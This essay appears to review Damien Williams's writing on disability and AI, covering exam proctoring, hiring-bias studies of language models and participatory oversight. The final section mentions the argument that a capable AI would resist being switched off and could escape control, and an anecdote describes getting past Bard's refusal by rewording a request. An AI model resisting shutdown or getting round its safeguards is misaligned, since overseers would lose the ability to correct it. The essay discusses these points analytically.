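Exam-proctoring software monitors students through their webcams and flags behaviour that its makers associate with cheating, such as looking away from the screen. A student who has tics or needs frequent breaks may be flagged and accused of cheating. Citing a 2020 article by Brown, Williams says that this software already endangers disabled students, but he does not say how often it wrongly flags them.

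Detectors of AI-written text can also lead to false accusations because they look for wording that resembles a language model's. In *On Bullshit Engines' Politics*, Williams suggests that neurodivergent people may be at risk because many of them "mask", or hide their usual manner to pass as typical, which can make their writing formal or stilted. He thinks human readers who believe they can always spot AI make the same mistake.

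The study he cites, by Weixin Liang and colleagues (2023), found that AI detectors were biased against non-native English writers, but it did not test neurodivergent writers. His evidence about neurodivergent writers comes from online posts by Janelle Shane and Rua M. Williams. Rua Williams reports a false accusation of using AI. Such reports show that detectors and readers make mistakes, but not that they make them more often with neurodivergent writers. Damien Williams also notes that OpenAI has had a way to put a hidden marker in its own text. A detector that looked for the marker would not have to judge writing style.

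### Chatbots and hiring

Williams's 2026 chapter extends his argument to large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce likely responses. He calls them "bullshit engines", after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for talk by someone who does not care whether it is true. According to Williams, a language model produces the answer a user is most likely to accept, whether or not it is true. He concludes that companies can make false answers less common but can never eliminate them.

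AI models can endanger disabled people by giving plausible advice that suits someone else's body. In *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) describe a blind user who asked how to fry an egg and was told to touch the hot pan to check whether the egg was done. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, developed a list of harms with disabled people and gave 175 prompts to three models. Two annotators with experience of disability judged each of the 525 answers, and another person settled disagreements. They found 23.6% of all answers harmful, including 13.9% of the answers to innocent questions.

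The researchers chose prompts that were likely to expose problems, so these rates don't represent everyday use. The answers were also hard to judge, and the two annotators disagreed on 27% of them. Their agreement on whether an answer was pitying was little better than chance.

Indifference to truth could explain the advice about the pan, but not why errors would count against disabled people in particular. Williams still needs his earlier argument about prejudice in the data to explain that. Hiring is a good way to test that argument, because researchers can change what a candidate says about disability and keep everything else the same.

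Williams writes that automated résumé sorters have begun to reject any résumé that mentions disability, and cites a 2024 study by Kate Glazko and colleagues. His claim is too sweeping, but there is good evidence of a penalty. In *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025) gave five small language models sets of three otherwise identical candidates. One said they had a disability, one said they did not and one declined to answer. Across about 102,000 trials, all five models chose the candidate without a disability most often. The explanation in one response was that this candidate had built a career "without needing accommodations".

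The models had to choose a candidate, and disability was the only difference between the candidates. The test therefore shows which candidates the models tend to choose, but not how much disability would matter if the candidates had different qualifications. One of the five models, GPT-4o-mini, more often chose candidates who disclosed a disability than those who declined to answer, which does not fit a rule of rejecting everyone who mentions a disability.

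In *ABLEIST*, Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025) had six language models generate 2,820 conversations between hiring managers about job candidates. They used another model, which they had checked against human judgements, to look for eight kinds of harm, including technoableism. At least one harm appeared in 99.7% of the conversations about disabled candidates. Four widely used filters for toxic language flagged none of these conversations.

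The same harms appeared in 43.3% of conversations about candidates with no stated identity, which suggests the definitions are broad. For example, a remark that blind people can be just as productive "with the right tools" counts as technoableism. Even so, the gap between the two figures is large. Developers have since replaced several of the models in these two studies, and newer ones may do better.

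Williams's 2026 chapter reports that generative systems recommend white men almost 100% of the time, but newer models show different results for race and gender in hiring tests. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applications each. They found that every model from 2024 or later treated Black and white candidates alike or favoured Black candidates by at most 3 percentage points, and most of these models favoured women or showed no gender gap. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) finds that language models favour women and Black candidates but penalize disabled candidates, who also gain the least from good credentials.

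This last study complicates Williams's account of where the prejudice comes from. The disability penalty was weak in models that had only learned from text, and it grew during alignment, the later training in which developers teach a model how to behave. So old text cannot be the whole explanation. Williams's chapter partly allows for this, because he asks who rates a model's answers and what those people count as "right".

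In *Disabling AI*, Williams says that his own trials with chatbots cannot be "dispositive", because users see only the inputs and outputs, not the training data or the connections inside the model. He is right that a few prompts cannot reveal a cause, but a large test with matched candidates can establish that a model treats disabled people worse, even if nobody can see inside it. Researchers can also now see inside some models. The alignment study examined how models represent disability internally, and found that the later training moved this representation towards lower odds of being hired, while it moved those of race and gender towards higher odds.

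## What does Williams want changed, and what are the objections?

Williams mostly writes about cyborgs and algorithmic systems separately, but he connects them in "Master and Servant", a 2020 post on his blog A Future Worth Thinking About. The post is about what Foucault called discipline, the ways institutions train and correct people's bodies. Someone with an insulin pump or a prosthetic limb usually needs licensed professionals to maintain it. Each repair and request adds to a file, and Williams warns that whoever holds the file could use it to monitor and control that person's life. He gives no example of this happening. But an insurer that refuses to pay to replace a worn-out part can already control what someone can do, without monitoring them.

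The same dependence can lead people to act for themselves. Williams mentions diabetics who make their own insulin, support groups that share advice on getting through benefits and insurance rules, and wheelchair users who block the entrances of government buildings. He counts all of this as resistance, though the risks differ greatly. Insulin of the wrong strength can kill, so the fact that people make their own may be more a sign of how badly the official supply has failed them than of their freedom.

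His last example is AI facial recognition, which works poorly on Black people and on faces changed by conditions such as cerebral palsy. Some Black and disabled activists would rather stay out of these systems than have engineers improve them. This preference is hard to reconcile with the remedy Williams proposed a year later, putting disabled people at the centre of AI research.

### Authority from the start

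In the 2021 talk, Williams said that nobody should develop algorithmic systems without the perspectives of marginalized people. He meant more than adding token members to a team or polling people for their opinions. In the conclusion of *Disabling AI*, he asks more specifically for marginalized people to have "meaningful oversight and authority" over the issues that most affect them. He wants changes to training data, design teams, funding, research questions and aims, and the education of chief executives. An ethics board that a company can dismiss when its advice is embarrassing would not be enough.

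He also holds companies legally and morally responsible for the harm their systems do, and says that nobody should expect the people harmed to work out the remedy. These demands are in tension, because anyone with authority over a system will end up doing a lot of work on it. Although Williams does not say so explicitly, they are compatible if that work is voluntary and paid, and if the company stays liable whether or not anyone does it.

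Williams wants these changes made early because he thinks later corrections leave the fault in place. He once asked Bard for code that would reproduce its sexist word associations, and it refused because the result would be discriminatory. When he used harmless words such as "canid" and "feline" instead, it wrote the code. The filter was clearly shallow, but code that a chatbot writes on request isn't reliable evidence about its internal weights.

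In *Bias Optimizers*, Williams (2024) adds proposals about generative systems. Companies would need people's permission to use their data and would keep a record of where it came from. Regulations would make companies tell users that chatbots are not truth-telling machines. He also imagines software that keeps rechecking its own associations and looking for alternatives, an automated form of bracketing, but he admits that some bias would always remain.

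Suppose a state agency wants software to assess how many hours of home care each applicant needs. Normally, it might write a specification, hire a company and invite a few disabled people to try the finished questionnaire. Under Williams's plan, people who receive home care would join a panel, with pay and votes, before the agency wrote the specification. They might begin by asking whether the agency wanted to speed up decisions or cut hours, and refuse to work on cutting hours. Then they would choose what the software should estimate. To estimate how much care people with a given diagnosis had received in the past, the company could train the software on old records. To estimate how much help an applicant needs to live where she wants, the company would probably have to collect new data, at greater cost. Later, the panel would need the power to suspend the software, and the agency and the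 company would have to find and compensate anyone who had wrongly lost hours.

Williams is less clear about how far the panel's authority would extend. If the legislature has paid for 1,000 hours and applicants need 1,500, no redesign will produce the other 500. Williams also doesn't say whether the panel would have a veto or what should happen when its members disagree.

### Inclusion or refusal

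A panel with real authority could also decide that the agency should not build the software. In the 2021 talk, Williams cites the sociologist Ruha Benjamin's view that perhaps some things should not exist, because there is no just way to develop them. His reading list includes a talk called "Don't Include Us, Thank You". Yet he also complains that automated vehicles fail to recognize wheelchair users, and the obvious remedy is to include more wheelchair users in the data.

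Part of this conflict disappears because a car has to detect that someone in a wheelchair is crossing the road but does not need to identify her, as police facial recognition does. However, the car's cameras also record her, and a company that keeps the footage could give it to the police. She might reasonably want the car to detect her and the company to delete the video.

Staying out of the data also doesn't reliably protect people unless the police stop using facial recognition. Software that recognizes a person poorly may fail to identify her, but it may also lead the police to mistake her for someone else. Williams himself describes a 2018 test in which Amazon's software falsely matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots.

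None of the texts discussed here gives a rule for choosing between inclusion and refusal. The closest is a passage in the 2026 chapter on "affordances", the features of a design that make some uses easier than others. Williams thinks people can push a system against its design and reduce its harms, but only to an extent, and that otherwise it will do whatever its design makes easiest. This suggests asking what a system makes easy. A pedestrian detector mainly makes it easier to brake in time, so inclusion makes sense. Facial recognition with a mugshot database makes it easier to find suspects, and better accuracy would not change that.

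Some tools are harder to classify. Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cripping AI* that AI companies restrict what their models reveal about people's identities, which can deprive blind users of information they need. A blind woman at a party may want to know who has just come in, while the man at the door may not want her phone to name him. If he is also disabled, giving authority to disabled people will not settle whose preference should prevail.

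### Whose experience decides?

Disabled people also disagree about how useful AI is. Murinko (2026), who has cerebral palsy, writes in *How AI Gave Me Access* that turning the pages of a casebook in law school was exhausting and sometimes impossible. His professors let him use online databases instead. He is now a civil rights attorney and uses AI, which he calls "a lifeline", to read and summarize complicated material. In a report published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, a deaf worker named Meyer says AI "is not perfect for us". Meyer lost his job when his company downsized, and thinks the lack of proper accommodations made him an easy target.

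Williams accepts that experiences differ. In Hoorf!'s *centering our human-ness in technological pursuits, with Dr. Damien Patrick Williams*, a podcast interview by the disabled artist Elle Billing, he says he has seen generative AI help people with ADHD, and that others who used it the same way got far worse results. He thinks cochlear implants should be available to anyone who wants one, and that nobody should expect deaf people to have one.

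Letting people choose works well when each person can have a different device, but not when they have to share one. Tang and colleagues note that on a video call, blind participants may care most about visual privacy while deaf participants want visual cues. In *Disabling AI*, Williams says there is no single answer, only "a shifting matrix of needs". That describes the problem but doesn't solve it. Tang and colleagues also acknowledge that many disabled people do not want to be called "crip", a slur that others have reclaimed, and that claiming the word can be a sign of privilege. An agency that recruited its panel through activist groups might never hear from an old man who has lost his hearing and does not think of himself as disabled.

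Still, this is a weak argument for leaving the decision to engineers, who would have to choose between the same people and would usually know less about their lives.

### What experience can and cannot find out

A person can know that a system harms her without knowing why. For example, researchers needed experiments to find that language models' penalty for disability grows during alignment, which no job applicant could have discovered on her own.

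But experience can expose technical faults too. Tang and colleagues report that people who stutter disagreed with the labels on more than 25% of the clips they checked in a widely cited dataset of stuttered speech. Annotators who did not stutter tended to rely on what they could hear, but a speaker who swaps words to avoid getting stuck can sound fluent, and someone who pauses on purpose can seem to stutter. Even professionals differ over the labels, so the disagreement does not prove which are right, but it does reveal a problem that collecting more clips and labelling them the same way would not fix.

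Experience can also show that engineers have chosen the wrong goal. Many navigation systems for blind people treat the widest open space as the best path. But blind walkers use objects along the way as landmarks, so the emptiest route can be worse for them, even if the software finds it accurately. Gloves that supposedly translate sign language also miss something their users need. They record the shape of the hands but not facial expressions, which deaf signers could have told the inventors are part of the language.

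People's own reports can also mislead. Tang and colleagues cite the deaf scholar De Meulder, who says many deaf people have coped with poor interpreting all their lives. They may treat a bad signing avatar as one more style to put up with, and so rate it too highly. Tang and colleagues therefore want teams with varied expertise to test such systems in real situations, such as watching the news. Williams could accept this, because he wants disabled AI researchers to lead, and they may have both technical training and the relevant experience. But his proposals deal much more with who takes part in building AI than with how they should test it.

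### AI that helps disabled people

Williams's main texts on AI barely mention tools that disabled people value. He is more generous in the Hoorf! interview, where he says transcription software with enough training data can be right 90 to 98% of the time. But he adds that generative AI has made it less reliable, and that he still spends about two hours correcting each hour of recording.

There is now stronger evidence of benefit. Chen, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Inclusive Work*, studied deaf and hard-of-hearing couriers on one of China's largest food-delivery platforms. They worked longer hours than non-disabled couriers and were less likely to quit, but they were slower and got worse ratings. Then the platform suddenly introduced an AI calling system, which let these couriers communicate with customers and restaurant staff through natural-sounding voices (Jamison 2026,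 *How Artificial Intelligence Is Reshaping Work for Americans with Disabilities*).

Chen and colleagues compared the change in these couriers' results with the change in non-disabled couriers' results over the same period, so anything that affected both groups equally, such as bad weather, should cancel out. The deaf and hard-of-hearing couriers became faster and received far fewer bad reviews, and the system closed a third of the hourly pay gap. The result is convincing unless something else changed for only the deaf and hard-of-hearing couriers at the same time.

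This is awkward for Williams, who often lists capitalism among the harmful values in AI. In the Hoover Institution's *AI For Hearing-Impaired Workers* (2026), two economists discuss how the profit motive drove the system's adoption. The platform made more money from these couriers, who also earned more. But the profit motive does not always lead companies to serve disabled people better. Billing told Williams that she was about to stop using a recording service that had added AI features but still had not labelled its buttons for blind users. Some disabled people may also lose their jobs to AI. Jamison describes a study in which AI reduced disabled people's employment at first, though the effect weakened over time and could reverse.

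In the interview, Williams objects to companies that push generative AI into everything and then answer critics by claiming that it helps disabled people. He does not reject useful tools, but the success of one calling system, which removed one obstacle, does not justify what these companies do.

### Redesigning AI or refusing to rank minds

Rua M. Williams calls this tactic the "Disability Diversion" in the 2025 book *Disabling Intelligences*. According to Quinn's (2026) review, also titled *Disabling Intelligences*, Rua Williams's main argument is that AI now divides minds into worthy and unworthy, as eugenics did with lives. The book does not oppose all new technology. It offers a four-stage "Just AI Toolkit" (specify, observe, assess and rewrite) that people can use to resist or change an unjust system, whether they are users, builders or officials.

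Tang and colleagues focus more on design. They want developers to expose assumptions about normal bodies, start from what disabled people know, and respect the work disabled people already do to make things accessible. Captioning software, for instance, often deletes stutters, but many people who stutter would like the option of keeping them. Tang and colleagues would also prefer tools that help hearing people learn to sign over gloves that translate signs.

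Both programmes criticize the usual idea of general intelligence. Tang and colleagues object that tests favour skills such as mathematics and fluent English, and want the idea of intelligence to include gesture and gaze. Rua Williams objects more fundamentally to ranking minds, which a broader test could still do. But ranking AI models by their mathematics does not in itself rank people by their worth, so the criticism applies when people take that further step. Rua Williams has some evidence that they do. In the interview *Disability and the Metaeugenic Heart of AI*, Rua Williams describes a study of computer science students who either failed to notice the fatal consequences of algorithmic decisions for disabled people or thought them inevitable and unremarkable.

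Damien Williams has something in common with both, since he wants disabled people to lead design but also doubts that some systems should exist. Rua Williams is warier of inclusion and tells those who offer it that "it is still your table". Rua Williams would still accept technology that temporarily fills a social gap, provided it makes the gap more visible and moves the public to close it. This is a more practical test than Damien Williams offers. The home-care software, for example, could meet it by publishing the 500 hours that applicants needed and the legislature did not fund.

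The makeup of Tang and colleagues' team shows how hard it is to put disabled people in charge. One of the four has experience of stuttering, but none is deaf or blind, although two of their three case studies are about deafness and blindness. They disclose this, and their work draws on years of research with disabled communities.

### Pauses, control and machine minds

Damien Williams also applies his argument about values to AI safety, the field concerned with keeping very capable systems under human control. In March 2023, an open letter called on companies to pause the development of more powerful models. None of the major companies did (Fortune, 2025). In *Bias Optimizers*, Williams responds that building these systems differently will take "more than a 'pause'". He is right that a pause on new models would do nothing for people harmed by existing résumé sorters and benefits software.

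In *Disabling AI*, Williams goes further and says that people who fear a machine will outsmart and destroy humanity have never asked why it would try to. This is mistaken, because safety researchers have argued for years that a system pursuing almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. Their argument does not depend on the system's makers being prejudiced.

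Williams also thinks that if companies really are on the way to a humanlike mind, the values in present systems matter even more, and he asks why anyone would want to make a mind out of them. In "Master and Servant" he calls AI "an algorithmic cop" and expects any machine mind that develops from it to rest on the principles of prisons, corporations and the military. A more capable system with today's prejudices could do more damage, for example by deciding every benefits claim in a country. But removing the prejudices would not make it controllable, and a system that did exactly what its owners wanted could still deny people home care.

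Williams also worries about how people might treat a conscious AI. He thinks that if activists build AI on anti-racist and disability-centred principles and it one day becomes conscious, Western society would almost certainly treat it as the "wrong kind" of person, as it has treated many human beings, and that it would need its own ways to resist. "Almost certainly" is too strong for a prediction about a being that may never exist, but the history he describes gives some reason for the worry.

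Calls for caution have changed since he wrote. In July 2026, employees of several AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to "pace" development. According to Fortune (2026), they did not ask any company to slow down yet. They warned about systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control. Like Williams, they were concerned with oversight.

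Present harms and the risk of losing control of AI can both warrant action. AlgorithmWatch works mainly on present problems. In *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), it takes long-term risks seriously but refuses to make humanlike AI its only focus. Some measures could address both kinds of risk, such as giving outside testers the power to stop a release. But testers checking whether a model might escape control would not notice that it steers benefits claimants into institutions unless someone thought to look for that.
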